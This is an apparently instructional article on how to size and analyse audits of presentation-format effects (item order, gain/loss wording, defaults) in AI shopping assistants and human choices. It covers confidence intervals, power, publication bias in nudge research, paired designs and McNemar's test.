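# Statistical power and multiple comparisons in audits of presentation format

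## What a presentation-format audit measures

A presentation-format audit is an experiment on an AI system. The auditor holds some content fixed, changes its presentation format, and records whether the system's choices or answers change. Presentation format covers the order, wording, layout and defaults used to present the content. The content may be a pair of products, a survey question or two texts that a model must compare.

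The standard behind such an audit is description invariance, a principle from decision theory. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, quotes the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman as saying that "the preference between options should be independent of their description". Ground beef that is 80% lean is also 20% fat, so a buyer who satisfies the principle pays the same price under either label.

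The auditor begins with a set of cases and a list of format dimensions to vary, such as item order. The possible settings of each dimension are its levels. The auditor randomly assigns levels to each case, records how the system or person responds, and compares the responses at two levels of a dimension. The format effect is the change in the outcome caused by switching the level of one dimension. Random assignment leaves no systematic difference between the two groups of cases except format, so any gap beyond chance variation must come from format.

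It is hard to change how something is presented without changing its content. Kühberger uses political scientist James Druckman's distinction between equivalent frames, which state the same facts in different words, and emphasis frames, which highlight different considerations. For example, aid to the poor can be described as a humanitarian act or as government spending, and a reader may have good reasons to respond differently to each. Only equivalent frames test description invariance. The same distinction applies to AI audits. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) reports 702,000 judgments from three AI judges, collected while the texts stayed the same. Some of the changes it tested, such as swapping the order of two texts, affected only format. Others added a claim that 80% of earlier readers preferred one text. The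 models were instructed to judge the text alone, so following the claim was a fault, but the claim adds information, so a response to it is not strictly a format effect.

### Models as subjects, and people as subjects

In some audits, the AI model itself does the choosing. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, sent AI shopping agents to a mock online shop. Each agent saw eight products in a grid of two rows and four columns and bought one. The researchers shuffled the positions at random, in 500 scenarios for each of eight product categories. All three models, which date from 2025, favored the top row but differed in which columns they favored. Position still mattered when the products appeared as a plain ranked list without pictures. The experiment also randomly varied prices, ratings and badges, but these are facts about the product, so position is its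 format dimension. *Evaluating Position Bias in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Bito, Ren and He, 2025) studied rankings instead of purchases. It gave a model the same candidate films or books in shuffled and reversed order and measured how far its rankings agreed.

Other audits measure people's choices or answers after an AI system has arranged the options or asked the questions. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 participants pick an e-book through a search page or a chat assistant. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, assigned 1,800 survey respondents either to standard questions or to a chatbot that asked follow-ups.

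Audits with human participants have very different budgets from audits of models. Salvi and colleagues paid each participant $2 for about 11 minutes, plus a bonus, and recruited about 400 people per condition. Barari and colleagues merged two types of follow-up question into one condition, partly because they feared they would lack the statistical power to study them separately. In *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) recorded 1,638,000 decisions from twelve models and one variant, and could ask every order-sensitive question twice with the options swapped. About 1.5 million of those decisions ran on a university supercomputer and took 349 hours of processor time, most of it for a single slow reasoning model. At $2 per participant and one choice each, 1,638,000 human choices would cost more than $3 million.

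Results on how presentation format affects a model's choices do not carry over to people's choices, or vice versa. A model that ignores item order when it buys for itself may still present options to people who are influenced by it.

### A running example: the shopping assistant

Suppose an AI shopping assistant helps a customer decide between two comparable products, such as two electric kettles. The auditor prepares many such pairs and marks one product in each as the reference product. The outcome is the choice share, the share of cases in which the reference product is chosen. It is near 50% because the products are closely matched. The audit varies six dimensions of the format with two levels each, which makes 64 possible formats.

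| Format dimension | One level | Other level |
|---|---|---|
| Item order | Reference product first | Reference product second |
| Gain or loss wording | "94% of buyers kept it" | "6% of buyers sent it back" |
| List or table | Two entries in a list | Two columns of a table |
| Preselected default | Reference product already ticked | Other product already ticked |
| Price position | Price opens each description | Price closes each description |
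| Question order | Assistant asks about budget, then use | Assistant asks about use, then budget |

The design can test either the AI assistant or people. In one version, a script plays the customer and the assistant makes the purchase. In the other, participants answer the assistant's questions and choose from the screen it composes. Defaults can affect AI models as well as people. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) found that models playing two economic games followed a pre-filled choice, and that how readily they did so depended on the sentence that introduced it.

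The auditor's smallest effect of interest is 2 percentage points. On a million purchases, a shift of that size moves a net 20,000 sales from one product to the other.

### Error and uncertainty in the example

Suppose the audit starts by varying only the position of the price and collects 1,000 choices with the price first and 1,000 with it last. The reference product gets 510 choices when the price is first and 500 when it is last, so the estimated format effect is 1 percentage point.

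The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. Here it is 2.2 points, more than twice the estimate. The 95% confidence interval for price position runs from −3.4 to +5.4 points. Over many repetitions of the audit, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true effect. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the 95% describes the procedure over the long run, not any single interval.

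A significance test assumes that price position makes no difference. Its P value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if that and every other assumption in the calculation were true. For the kettles it is about 0.65, so a gap of this size would not be unusual. The significance level is the cut-off that the auditor sets beforehand, usually 5%. At that level, the auditor will report a price-position effect only if P is 0.05 or lower.

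An auditor can make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a report of an effect that does not exist, such as announcing that price position sways customers when it does not. The significance level limits the probability of this mistake. A false negative is a failure to detect a real effect, such as finding nothing when price position moves the choice share by 2 points. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists, so higher power means fewer false negatives. With 1,000 choices per level, the power to detect a true 2-point effect is only about 15%, so about 85 in 100 such audits would miss it.

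Finally, the margin is the largest format effect that the auditor agrees in advance to treat as negligible. For the shopping assistant, it is 2 percentage points in either direction. Unlike the other quantities, the margin has no formula, so someone has to decide how much distortion is tolerable.

### What "format-invariant" means

Exact invariance means that format has no effect at all. Counting choices can never establish it, because a confidence interval always has some width. It is also not very plausible when the subjects are people. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, cite the statistician John Tukey's remark that the effects of two things always differ at some decimal place. Software can be an exception. Von 1.3, one of the models that Mozo Quesada and colleagues audited, scores options by a method that does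 not depend on their order. The model's design, rather than a count of its choices, assures invariance to order, but gain or loss wording could still change its answer.

Format invariance is useful as the weaker claim that a system has no format effect larger than a stated margin. With a margin of 2 points, the shopping assistant is format-invariant if none of the six dimensions shifts the choice share by more than that. It might well fail with a margin of 1 point, so a claim of invariance is incomplete unless it states the margin. The small price-position audit supports neither this claim nor the stronger claim of no effect at all, because its interval contains zero but also effects well past 2 points. Showing that an effect lies inside the margin requires an equivalence test.

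All of this concerns averages, which can stay the same while individual decisions change. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000 product pairs twice, once with the price first and once with the price last. Putting the price first switches its choice to the reference product in 60 pairs and away from it in 50. The average shift is (60 − 50)/1,000, or 1 percentage point. The flip rate, the share of pairs in which the choice differs between the two formats, is (60 + 50)/1,000, or 11%.

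Gaps of this kind occur in real audits. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, reversed the answer options of 1,700 examination questions. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol changed 170 answers: 62 from wrong to right, 56 from right to wrong and 52 from one wrong option to another. Its score rose by six questions, about a third of a percentage point. Effects can also cancel across kinds of content. In Agrawal and Mamidi's audit, placing a text first gave it an advantage of 4.6 points when the model Perplexity Decider judged humor and a disadvantage of 4.4 points when it judged helpfulness, so pooling the two tasks would leave almost no effect.

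Flip rates can include changes that format didn't cause, since a model may answer the same request differently each time. Song and colleagues sent each question eight times in the original order, and GPT-6.1-sol gave the same answer all eight times on only 82% of them. Repeating identical requests gives a baseline rate of disagreement. In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026), repeats with one option order disagreed 7.8% of the time on a set of cybersecurity questions, and requests with different orders disagreed 37.8% of the time, so order clearly had an effect beyond the baseline. Flip rates also depend on which answers are allowed. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for advice, giving the same probability in gain or loss wording. The recommendation changed category in 32.4% of comparisons, but it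 switched between yes and no in only 0.63%. Nearly all the other changes were into or out of "uncertain".

Experiments on people usually can't detect flips. A participant who has just chosen a kettle can't judge the same pair afresh in another format, so experiments tend to show each person one format and compare groups. This measures only the average shift. That may be enough for a seller, but a customer receives one recommendation, and a claim about individual recommendations needs a limit on the flip rate as well as a margin for the average.

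### Why small audits mislead

The effects that matter here are often a few points or less, and halving the standard error takes four times as many choices. A design that works for large effects can therefore be useless for small ones. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026) drew 30 responses for each combination of model, scenario and wording, enough to detect effects of 0.30 or more with 80% power, and measured an average instability of 0.52. In the kettle audit, 30 choices per level would give a standard error of 13 points, when the margin is only 2 points.

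Each additional dimension adds another test and another chance of a false positive. Even if the assistant had no format effects, six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive in about 26% of audits. Real audits run far more than six tests. Agrawal and Mamidi's main analysis contains 369, and their secondary analysis contains 1,656. Without the correction they applied, the main analysis would yield about 18 false positives if none of the tested effects existed.

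Murphy and colleagues examined 599 psychology articles that discussed a non-significant result and estimated that 76% to 85% of such articles treat it as a sign that the effect is absent. Only 4% to 8% raise the possibility that the effect exists but the study failed to detect it. The same interpretation appears in AI research. Salvi and colleagues compared a search page with a chat assistant, both of which put sponsored books first without arguing for them. Participants chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time on the search page and 26.8% of the time in the chat. The 4.4-point difference was not significant, and the researchers reported that the chat interface did not alter the rate. But they had planned their sample to detect effects of about 10 points, and their standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly −1.6 to +10.4 points before any correction for multiple comparisons. The data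 are compatible with no effect, but also with an effect five times the margin in the kettle audit.

Other AI studies report null results better. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) found no disparity in its models' opioid decisions, but noted that on six cases the intervals could not exclude differences of about 20 points. It reported "no detected difference, not evidence that none exists". *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) describes many nonsignificant comparisons between AI models as a mere lack of resolution. According to *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a null result means nothing without a detection floor, a statement of the smallest effect the audit could have found.

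## How large framing and order effects are

An auditor has to choose a sample size before collecting data, and the right size depends on how large the format effects are likely to be. Effects in published experiments range from zero to 50 percentage points. Much of this variation is real, because some formats influence people and models far more than others, but some comes from small studies that were published only because they overestimated the effect.

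Psychologists usually report such effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual responses vary). For a choice share near 50%, the standard deviation is about 50 percentage points, so multiplying d by 50 roughly converts it to percentage points. For example, d = 0.50 is about 25 points. The 2-point margin in the kettle audit is d = 0.04, a fifth of what psychologists conventionally call a small effect.

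### Question order and wording in people

In a September 1997 poll, Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half of the respondents heard the Clinton question first and half heard the Gore question first. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) reports that Clinton's rating was 50% when his question came first and 57% when it came second, while Gore's was 68% when his came first and 60% when it came second. Order therefore moved Clinton's rating by 7 points and Gore's by 8. The share of respondents who gave different answers about the two men hardly changed, at 22.1% in one order and 22.5% in the other, so a pollster who tracked only that share would have missed the effect.

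The best-known wording effect is much larger. In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Among participants who read about lives saved, 72% chose the certain option, compared with 22% of those who read it described as "400 people will die". Fewer than 20 people per wording would usually be enough to detect a 50-point difference.

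Few wording effects are that large. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Each experiment described a moral choice in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost. In experiments where each participant saw only one wording, the average effect was d = 0.50, or about 25 percentage points on an evenly split choice. The average fell to d = 0.22, or about 11 points, after the researchers adjusted for publication bias, the tendency of significant results to be published more often than non-significant ones.

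The size of the experiments helps explain the drop. They averaged about 178 participants per effect. With 89 people per wording, an estimate has to reach about d = 0.29 to be significant, so an accurate estimate of the adjusted average, 0.22, would have counted as a null result.

### The dispute over nudges

The largest body of evidence concerns nudges, which are changes to how a choice is set up that steer people without forbidding any option or much altering its cost. A nudge can be a change in wording, item order or default, but it can also be a text message reminder, so this literature covers more than presentation format. In early 2022 the psychologist Stephanie Mertens and three colleagues pooled 447 effects from 212 publications and reported an average of d = 0.43, or about 21 percentage points on an evenly split choice. The same journal published three critical letters that July.

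Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, plotted the individual effects and found that in most domains they stop abruptly at or just below zero. Some nudges should backfire, if only by chance, and the most likely reason such results are missing is that researchers or journals held them back. A few very large effects also pulled the average up, so 63% of the effects were below it.

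Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three bias corrections to the same data and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08, which correspond to between zero and 4 points on an even choice. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, estimated d = 0.04, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.14. That estimate equals the kettle audit's margin, and the top of the interval corresponds to 7 points. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, describes a later synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million participants. Its average is also indistinguishable from zero after correction.

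For nudges as a whole, "no evidence" means that the data favored neither a zero nor a nonzero average effect. Maier and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit these two possibilities, and it was 0.95. For nudges that supply information, they found strong evidence against an average effect. For nudges that change the structure of the choice, the group closest to presentation format, they estimated d = 0.12 with an interval from 0.00 to 0.43. For a choice that would otherwise split evenly, that interval corresponds to a shift of 0 to 21 percentage points.

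Mertens and colleagues had checked for publication bias themselves. Their sensitivity analysis gave an average effect of 0.31 if the bias was moderate and 0.08 if it was severe, and they thought the evidence only partly supported severe bias. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many unfavorable results went unpublished, which nobody can observe from the published record.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* points out that the corrected averages depend on an assumption that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. About 91% of the published effects are positive, so a symmetric curve centered near zero implies many unpublished negative effects to balance them. A lopsided distribution, with many tiny positive effects and a few large ones, could produce the same published record. The re-analysis also averages the positive true effects alone and gets d = 0.26 under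 one model and 0.44 under another. These figures are weak evidence that nudges usually work, because the positive half of any widely spread distribution has a positive average, even if the whole is centered on zero. The spread matters more to an auditor. The models put the standard deviation of the true effects at 0.3 to 0.5, or 15 to 25 percentage points on a choice that would otherwise split evenly, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any particular format.

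In *Meaningless Means #1*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) reject both the original average and the corrected ones. The largest food effect in the meta-analysis, d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta when served bigger portions, which is a change of content rather than format. The smallest food effect, d = −0.24, came from a change of format. In that experiment, 750 people chose dinner from a restaurant menu, and fewer picked a vegetarian dish when those dishes had their own section. That section also came last, whereas the ordinary menu listed a vegetarian dish first, so layout and item order changed together. A later study balanced the order and still found the effect.

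The bloggers also doubt the corrections for publication bias. Maier and colleagues estimated an effect of zero for financial decisions, with no variation between studies, which would mean that neither a default insurance policy nor a reminder about a loan has any effect. Publication bias can also make effects look smaller than they are, since few researchers test a nudge whose effect is obvious.

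### Trials without a publication filter

With a complete set of trials, researchers don't have to guess about missing results. DellaVigna and Linos (2020) obtained such a set from two teams that run behavioral experiments for American government agencies and had kept a record of every trial. The Office of Evaluation Sciences works with the federal government, and the North American office of the Behavioural Insights Team works mostly with cities. Their paper, *RCTs to Scale*, compares these trials with nudge experiments from academic journals, using the same criteria for both. The outcome in each case was take-up, the share of people who did what the nudge encouraged.

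| | Academic journals | Two nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Nudges | 74 | 243 |
| Participants | 505,337 | More than 23 million |
| Average take-up without the nudge | 26.0% | 17.2% |
| Average effect of a nudge | 8.7 points | 1.4 points |
| Median number of people per nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Median minimum detectable effect | 6.3 points | 0.8 points |

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a design detects with a stated power, here 80%. The typical journal experiment could not reliably detect an effect of 1.4 points, or even 5 points.

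The journal results also show signs of selective publication. DellaVigna and Linos took the strongest result from each trial and found more than four times as many just above the threshold for significance as just below it. The nudge units' results show no such jump. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial with no significant result had about a 10% chance of being written up and published. Correcting for that selection lowers the journal average from 8.7 to 3.2 points, with a standard error of 1.9. The journal experiments with high power had effects of about 1 point, similar to those of the nudge units.

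Publication bias may not explain the whole gap. Academics more often met participants in person or redesigned the choice itself, while the nudge units mostly sent letters and emails. When statistical power is left out of the analysis, such differences account for two-thirds of the gap. The two explanations overlap, because in-person experiments also tend to be small. In *Meaningless Means #2*, another Data Colada post, Uri, Joe and Leif (2022) object that the 8.7-point average, too, mixes unlike studies.

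Neither average can be used to forecast effects for a shopping assistant, because a letter urging soldiers to rejoin a savings plan has little in common with a choice between a list and a table. But the nudge units' trials show that the effects of ordinary changes in wording and design can average less than 2 points when researchers test them on enough people and report every result.

### Defaults

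Defaults are the clearest exception. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan et al., 2019) pooled 58 datasets with 73,675 participants. Each dataset compared an opt-out choice, where the option applies unless the person declines it, with an opt-in choice, where the person has to ask for it. The average effect was d = 0.68. In the datasets with a yes-or-no outcome, opt-out raised uptake by an average of 27 percentage points.

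The results varied widely. Defaults significantly increased uptake in 46 datasets, had no significant effect in ten, and significantly reduced uptake in two. They worked better for consumer purchases than for environmental choices. The researchers checked for publication bias with a method that uses gaps in the pattern of results to estimate missing studies. The check suggested that the missing studies had larger effects and that including them would raise the average to 0.80, but the researchers warn that such checks are unreliable when results vary this much. Szaszi and colleagues make an exception for defaults, but otherwise see no reason to expect large and consistent effects from nudges.

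DellaVigna and Linos left defaults out of their main analysis. The nudge units had tested only two defaults, in a single trial, because institutional constraints largely ruled them out. Partly for that reason, the researchers regard 1.4 points as a likely lower bound on what behavioral science can achieve.

In the kettle audit, the preselected default might shift the choice share by more than ten times the margin, and the position of the price by less than the margin. About 50 choices per level would usually be enough to detect a 27-point default effect, but would give almost no information about the other five dimensions.

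### Models as choosers

Studies of AI models often report how frequently a model picks the first of two options. If each option comes first equally often, doubling this percentage and subtracting 100 gives the format effect in percentage points. For example, a model that picks the first option 51% of the time chooses the reference product, on average, 2 points more often when it comes first than when it comes second. That difference is already at the kettle audit's margin.

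In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) gave AI models pairs of headphones or coffee machines with matching ratings and specifications and asked which to recommend. OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o picked the first option in 56.3% of trials, which implies a position effect of about 13 points. When the descriptions gave it little reason to prefer either product, the rate rose to about 65%, an effect of about 30 points. The kettle pairs resemble this second case because they were chosen to be closely matched. Jev, a model that returns a probability for each option instead of text, picked the first option 60.1% of the time. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B did so about 97% of the time, so it was hardly comparing the products. Averaged over both orders, its choices would split almost evenly between the two products and look like indifference.

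The same experiment included rewordings that left the facts unchanged. One product carried the sentence "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the positively worded product 72% of the time and the other 28%, a gap of 44 points. Amazon's Nova Micro chose the positively worded product 97% of the time, and Llama-3.3-70B chose it 50% of the time, which is no effect. When the researchers restated a percentage as a fraction, GPT-4o would pay no extra for either version. The size of the effect can therefore vary widely between rewordings, even for a single model.

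Position effects can also favor the second option. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, re-analyzed an experiment in which models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same product, research paper or film. In the 27 runs that recorded position, the first-option rate ranged from 10.9% to 92.3%. In the median run, the model chose the same slot in both orders for 40% of the items, so position alone decided those choices. Even on the same day, two runs of GPT-3.5 on the same comparison of film summaries gave first-option rates of 11% and 49%. These models are old and their rates are no guide to current ones, but this instability is a reason not to plan an audit around a single earlier measurement.

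Question order can matter just as much when a model plays a survey respondent. In *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel*, Kim and Cho (2026) had Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash answer a 36-item questionnaire as 1,141 fictional Koreans. The model answered three times in a fixed order and once in an order randomized separately for each persona. The table gives the change from the first fixed-order run to the random-order run.

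| Service the persona uses | Fixed order | Random order | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-form video | 33.4% | 60.1% | +26.7 |
| Paid subscriptions | 40.1% | 49.8% | +9.6 |
| Generative AI | 41.1% | 46.9% | +5.8 |
| Social networks | 49.5% | 53.2% | +3.7 |
| Metaverse | 1.6% | 3.3% | +1.6 |
| YouTube | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0 |
| Messaging | 98.2% | 97.5% | −0.7 |
| Video streaming | 64.1% | 62.7% | −1.5 |

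The first five changes are statistically significant. But repeats of the fixed order differed from one another by up to 2.8 points, so the metaverse change is no larger than the model's ordinary variation. An auditor who asked about only one topic could have found almost no order effect (messaging) or a very large one (short-form video).

Some models hardly vary their answers to a given question. Kang put pairs of yes-or-no questions to Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, and under the main instructions its answers were nearly certain for 17 of the 18 pairs. For a model like this, a change of format either leaves an answer the same or reverses it, so the effect on one question is close to 0 or close to 100 points. An average effect of 2 points then means that a net 2 questions in 100 switch.

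Models are not always more sensitive to position than people. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, showed 13 models a list of 48 song titles in random order and asked for four picks, with 1,440 simulated listeners per model. Most models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, spread their picks roughly evenly over the list. Two small models, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini, modestly favored the top. Human participants in the earlier experiment that this one was based on favored the top much more strongly, probably because few people work through 48 titles. The comparison is loose because the people listened to songs while the models read lyrics. A preference of a point or two, the size that matters in the kettle audit, could also be too small to see on a chart of the picks.

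The size of a format effect therefore depends on the format and on who or what is choosing. It is reasonable to expect an effect of one or two percentage points for letters and emails to the public, but that estimate is far too low for defaults and for item order with some models.

### Why published sizes mislead planning

An auditor who plans the kettle audit around the journal average of 8.7 points needs about 520 choices per level, assuming a choice share near 50%, a two-sided significance level of 5% and 80% power. An effect of 1.4 points, about one-sixth as large, requires about 20,000 choices per level, almost 40 times as many. The next section explains the formula behind these numbers.

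Suppose the auditor collects 520 choices per level and the true effect is 1.4 points. The standard error is 3.1 points, so an estimate has to reach about 6.1 points to be significant. Only about 7 in 100 such audits will produce a significant estimate. Those estimates will average 7.4 points in magnitude, more than five times the true effect, and about one in nine will have the wrong direction.

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin named these two mistakes in 2014. A magnitude error is the exaggeration of an effect among significant results, and a sign error is a significant result in the wrong direction. Both can occur without misconduct or miscalculation. When the true effect is well below the threshold for significance, only a chance overestimate can reach it. Jason Collins's blog post *How big is the effect of a nudge?* makes the same argument about the nudge meta-analysis,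 quoting a critic's warning that noisy studies selected for significance will necessarily yield large estimates.

The 7.4-point figure is not far from the journal average of 8.7, and the journal experiments had a median of 484 people per nudge. If every nudge had a true effect of 1.4 points and journals printed only significant results in the expected direction, the published results could look much as they do. A large published average is therefore compatible with small true effects. The calculation doesn't prove that the journal effects are illusory, because real journals are less strict and true effects vary between nudges.

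The table below applies the same reasoning to an auditor who wants to detect a true effect of 2 points but plans for a different effect size.

| Effect the auditor plans for | Choices per level | Power to detect a true 2-point effect | Average size of a significant estimate | Significant estimates with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 points (defaults) | 50 | 5% | 23.5 points | 28% |
| 8.7 points (journals) | 520 | 10% | 7.5 points | 5% |
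| 3.2 points (journals, corrected) | 3,800 | 41% | 3.1 points | Under 0.1% |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 80% | 2.2 points | Under 0.1% |

The audit in the first row is barely more likely to report an effect than it would be if none existed. Even an audit based on the corrected journal average misses a 2-point effect more than half the time.

Expert judgment is a poor guide to effect size, because experts read the same journals. DellaVigna and Linos asked forecasters to predict the average effect in the nudge units' trials, and the median prediction was 4 percentage points. An audit planned for an effect that size would collect about 2,450 choices per level and would detect a true effect of 1.4 points only about one time in six. Forecasters who run nudge trials professionally did better, with a median prediction of 1.95 points.

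A small pilot doesn't solve the problem either. With 500 choices per level, the standard error is about 3 points, so the estimate for any one dimension could easily be 5 points too high or too low. If the auditor follows up only the dimensions that reach significance in the pilot, the pilot estimates for those dimensions will be exaggerated in the same way as the published ones. It is safer to plan for the smallest effect that would matter, which is 2 points in the kettle audit, and to use the literature only to judge which dimensions might have much larger effects.

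## Sample size for one format comparison

Once the auditor has chosen 2 percentage points as the smallest effect of interest, they can calculate the sample size from the standard error. The example here uses one format dimension of the kettle audit, the position of the price, and assumes at first that each product pair appears in only one format.

### Two separate groups of choices

Score each choice 1 if it goes to the reference product and 0 if it doesn't. If the reference product's true share is p, a single score has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a share of 50%. Averaging n independent choices divides that variance by n. The format effect is the difference between two such averages, and the variances of separate groups add up, so the standard error of the difference is

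√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares at the two levels and n is the number of choices per level. With 1,000 choices per level and shares near 50%, this gives the 2.2 points of the earlier price-position audit.

At the two-sided 5% level, an estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true effect in a bell curve, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its center. For 80% power, the true effect therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting the effect δ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

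n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / δ²

For a 2-point effect, δ is 0.02, and n is about 7.85 × 0.50 / 0.0004, or 9,810 choices per level.

| True effect | Standard error required | Choices per level | Choices in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.79 points | 1,570 | 3,140 |
| 2 points | 0.71 points | 9,810 | 19,620 |
| 1 point | 0.36 points | 39,200 | 78,400 |

Halving the effect quadruples the sample because the standard error has to halve too, and it shrinks only with the square root of n.

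The other two inputs are conventions. For 90% power, 1.28 replaces 0.84 and the 2-point audit grows to about 13,100 choices per level. At 80% power, a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in only one direction, would need about 7,730. *Minimum Detectable Effects* (Bloom, 1995) recommends one-sided tests for social programs because an ineffective program and a harmful one call for the same decision. That reasoning doesn't apply to the kettle audit, where a shift in either direction takes sales from one of the products.

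### Base rates, unequal groups and tolerances

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a more general formula. Their audits compare an algorithm's results for two groups of people, but the arithmetic is the same for two levels of a format dimension:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [V₁/s + V₂/(1 − s)] / (δ − t)²

N is the total sample, V₁ and V₂ are the variances of a single outcome in the two groups, s is the fraction of the sample in the first group, and t is the tolerance, the gap the auditor will accept.

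For a choice share, the variance p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, so the kettle audit needs the most choices to detect an effect of a given size in points. If the reference product's share were near 10%, a 2-point effect would need about 3,530 choices per level, but it would be a fifth of the product's sales. Detecting the same proportional change as in the kettle audit, 2 parts in 50, would mean detecting a 0.4-point effect, which would need about 88,300 choices per level.

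The tutorial's worked example is a model that predicts whether people earn more than $50,000. It predicted a high income for 35% of Black people and 44% of white people in the test data. Detecting that 9.3-point gap takes about 855 people if the auditor divides the sample almost equally between the groups. But Black people made up only 7% of the data, and with that split the same formula gives about 3,200. The groups differed by only 0.3 points in the share of low-income predictions that were correct, and detecting that gap would take 846,671 people.

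Mildly unequal groups reduce power only slightly. Bloom calculated that a 60/40 split raises the smallest reliably detectable effect by 2%, and a 70/30 split by 9%. An auditor who assigns formats can use equal groups. A shop that shows a new layout to only 7% of its live customers would need about 75,400 choices in total to detect a 2-point effect, compared with 19,620 for equal groups.

The tolerance affects the sample size when the auditor wants to show that an effect exceeds it, not just that the effect differs from zero. If the true effect is 3 points and the tolerance is 2, the formula divides by the square of the 1-point difference, and the audit needs 39,200 choices per level. Singh and colleagues note that an internal auditor may prefer to reverse the hypotheses and try to show that the model is fair, which requires an equivalence test and a different calculation.

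### The same case in both formats

An auditor of an AI model can usually show it each product pair twice, once in each format. Score a product pair +1 if putting the price first moves the choice to the reference product, −1 if it moves the choice away, and 0 if the choice stays the same. The average score is the format effect. Squaring the scores turns every flip into 1, so the average squared score is the flip rate f, and the variance of a score is f − δ². The sample size becomes

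n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (f − δ²) / δ²

where n counts product pairs. For a 2-point effect, the δ² in the numerator is small enough to ignore. At a flip rate of 10%, n is about 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.0004, or 1,960 product pairs. Each appears twice, so the audit collects 3,920 choices, a fifth of what separate groups require.

Pairing saves more when the flip rate is lower. The audit needs about 980 product pairs at a flip rate of 5% and about 7,460 at 38%, the rate at which shuffled options changed answers in the cybersecurity test described earlier. At 50% it needs 9,810, and pairing saves nothing because two unrelated choices between evenly matched products also differ half the time.

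A small pilot can estimate the flip rate, even though it can't measure a 2-point effect. If 50 of 500 product pairs flip, the 95% interval for the flip rate runs from roughly 7% to 13%. A cautious auditor would plan for a flip rate of 13%, which requires about 2,550 product pairs.

Pairing can reduce the number of questions needed to compare different models. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, re-analyzed 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard on which all the models answered the same questions. Paired analysis needed fewer questions in every comparison, by a factor of 1.33 to 5.39 (median 2.15). Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, worked through a hypothetical comparison in which the paired difference had a variance of 1/9, equivalent to a flip rate of about 11%. Detecting a 3-point difference would then take 969 questions.

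Kotawala also warns against a shortcut that gives about half the correct sample size. It takes a formula containing the variance of only one share and multiplies the result by 1 minus the correlation between the paired answers. For shares of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, the shortcut gives 515 pairs instead of the correct 1,028. Calculating directly from the flip rate avoids this error.

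### McNemar's test

The usual significance test for paired yes-or-no outcomes is McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the cases that changed. A product pair in which the reference product wins under both formats gives no indication of which format favors it, and neither does one in which it loses under both. If price position has no average effect, each flip is equally likely to go in either direction, like a coin toss. With b flips toward the reference product and c away from it, the test statistic is

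z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and the result is significant at the 5% level if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

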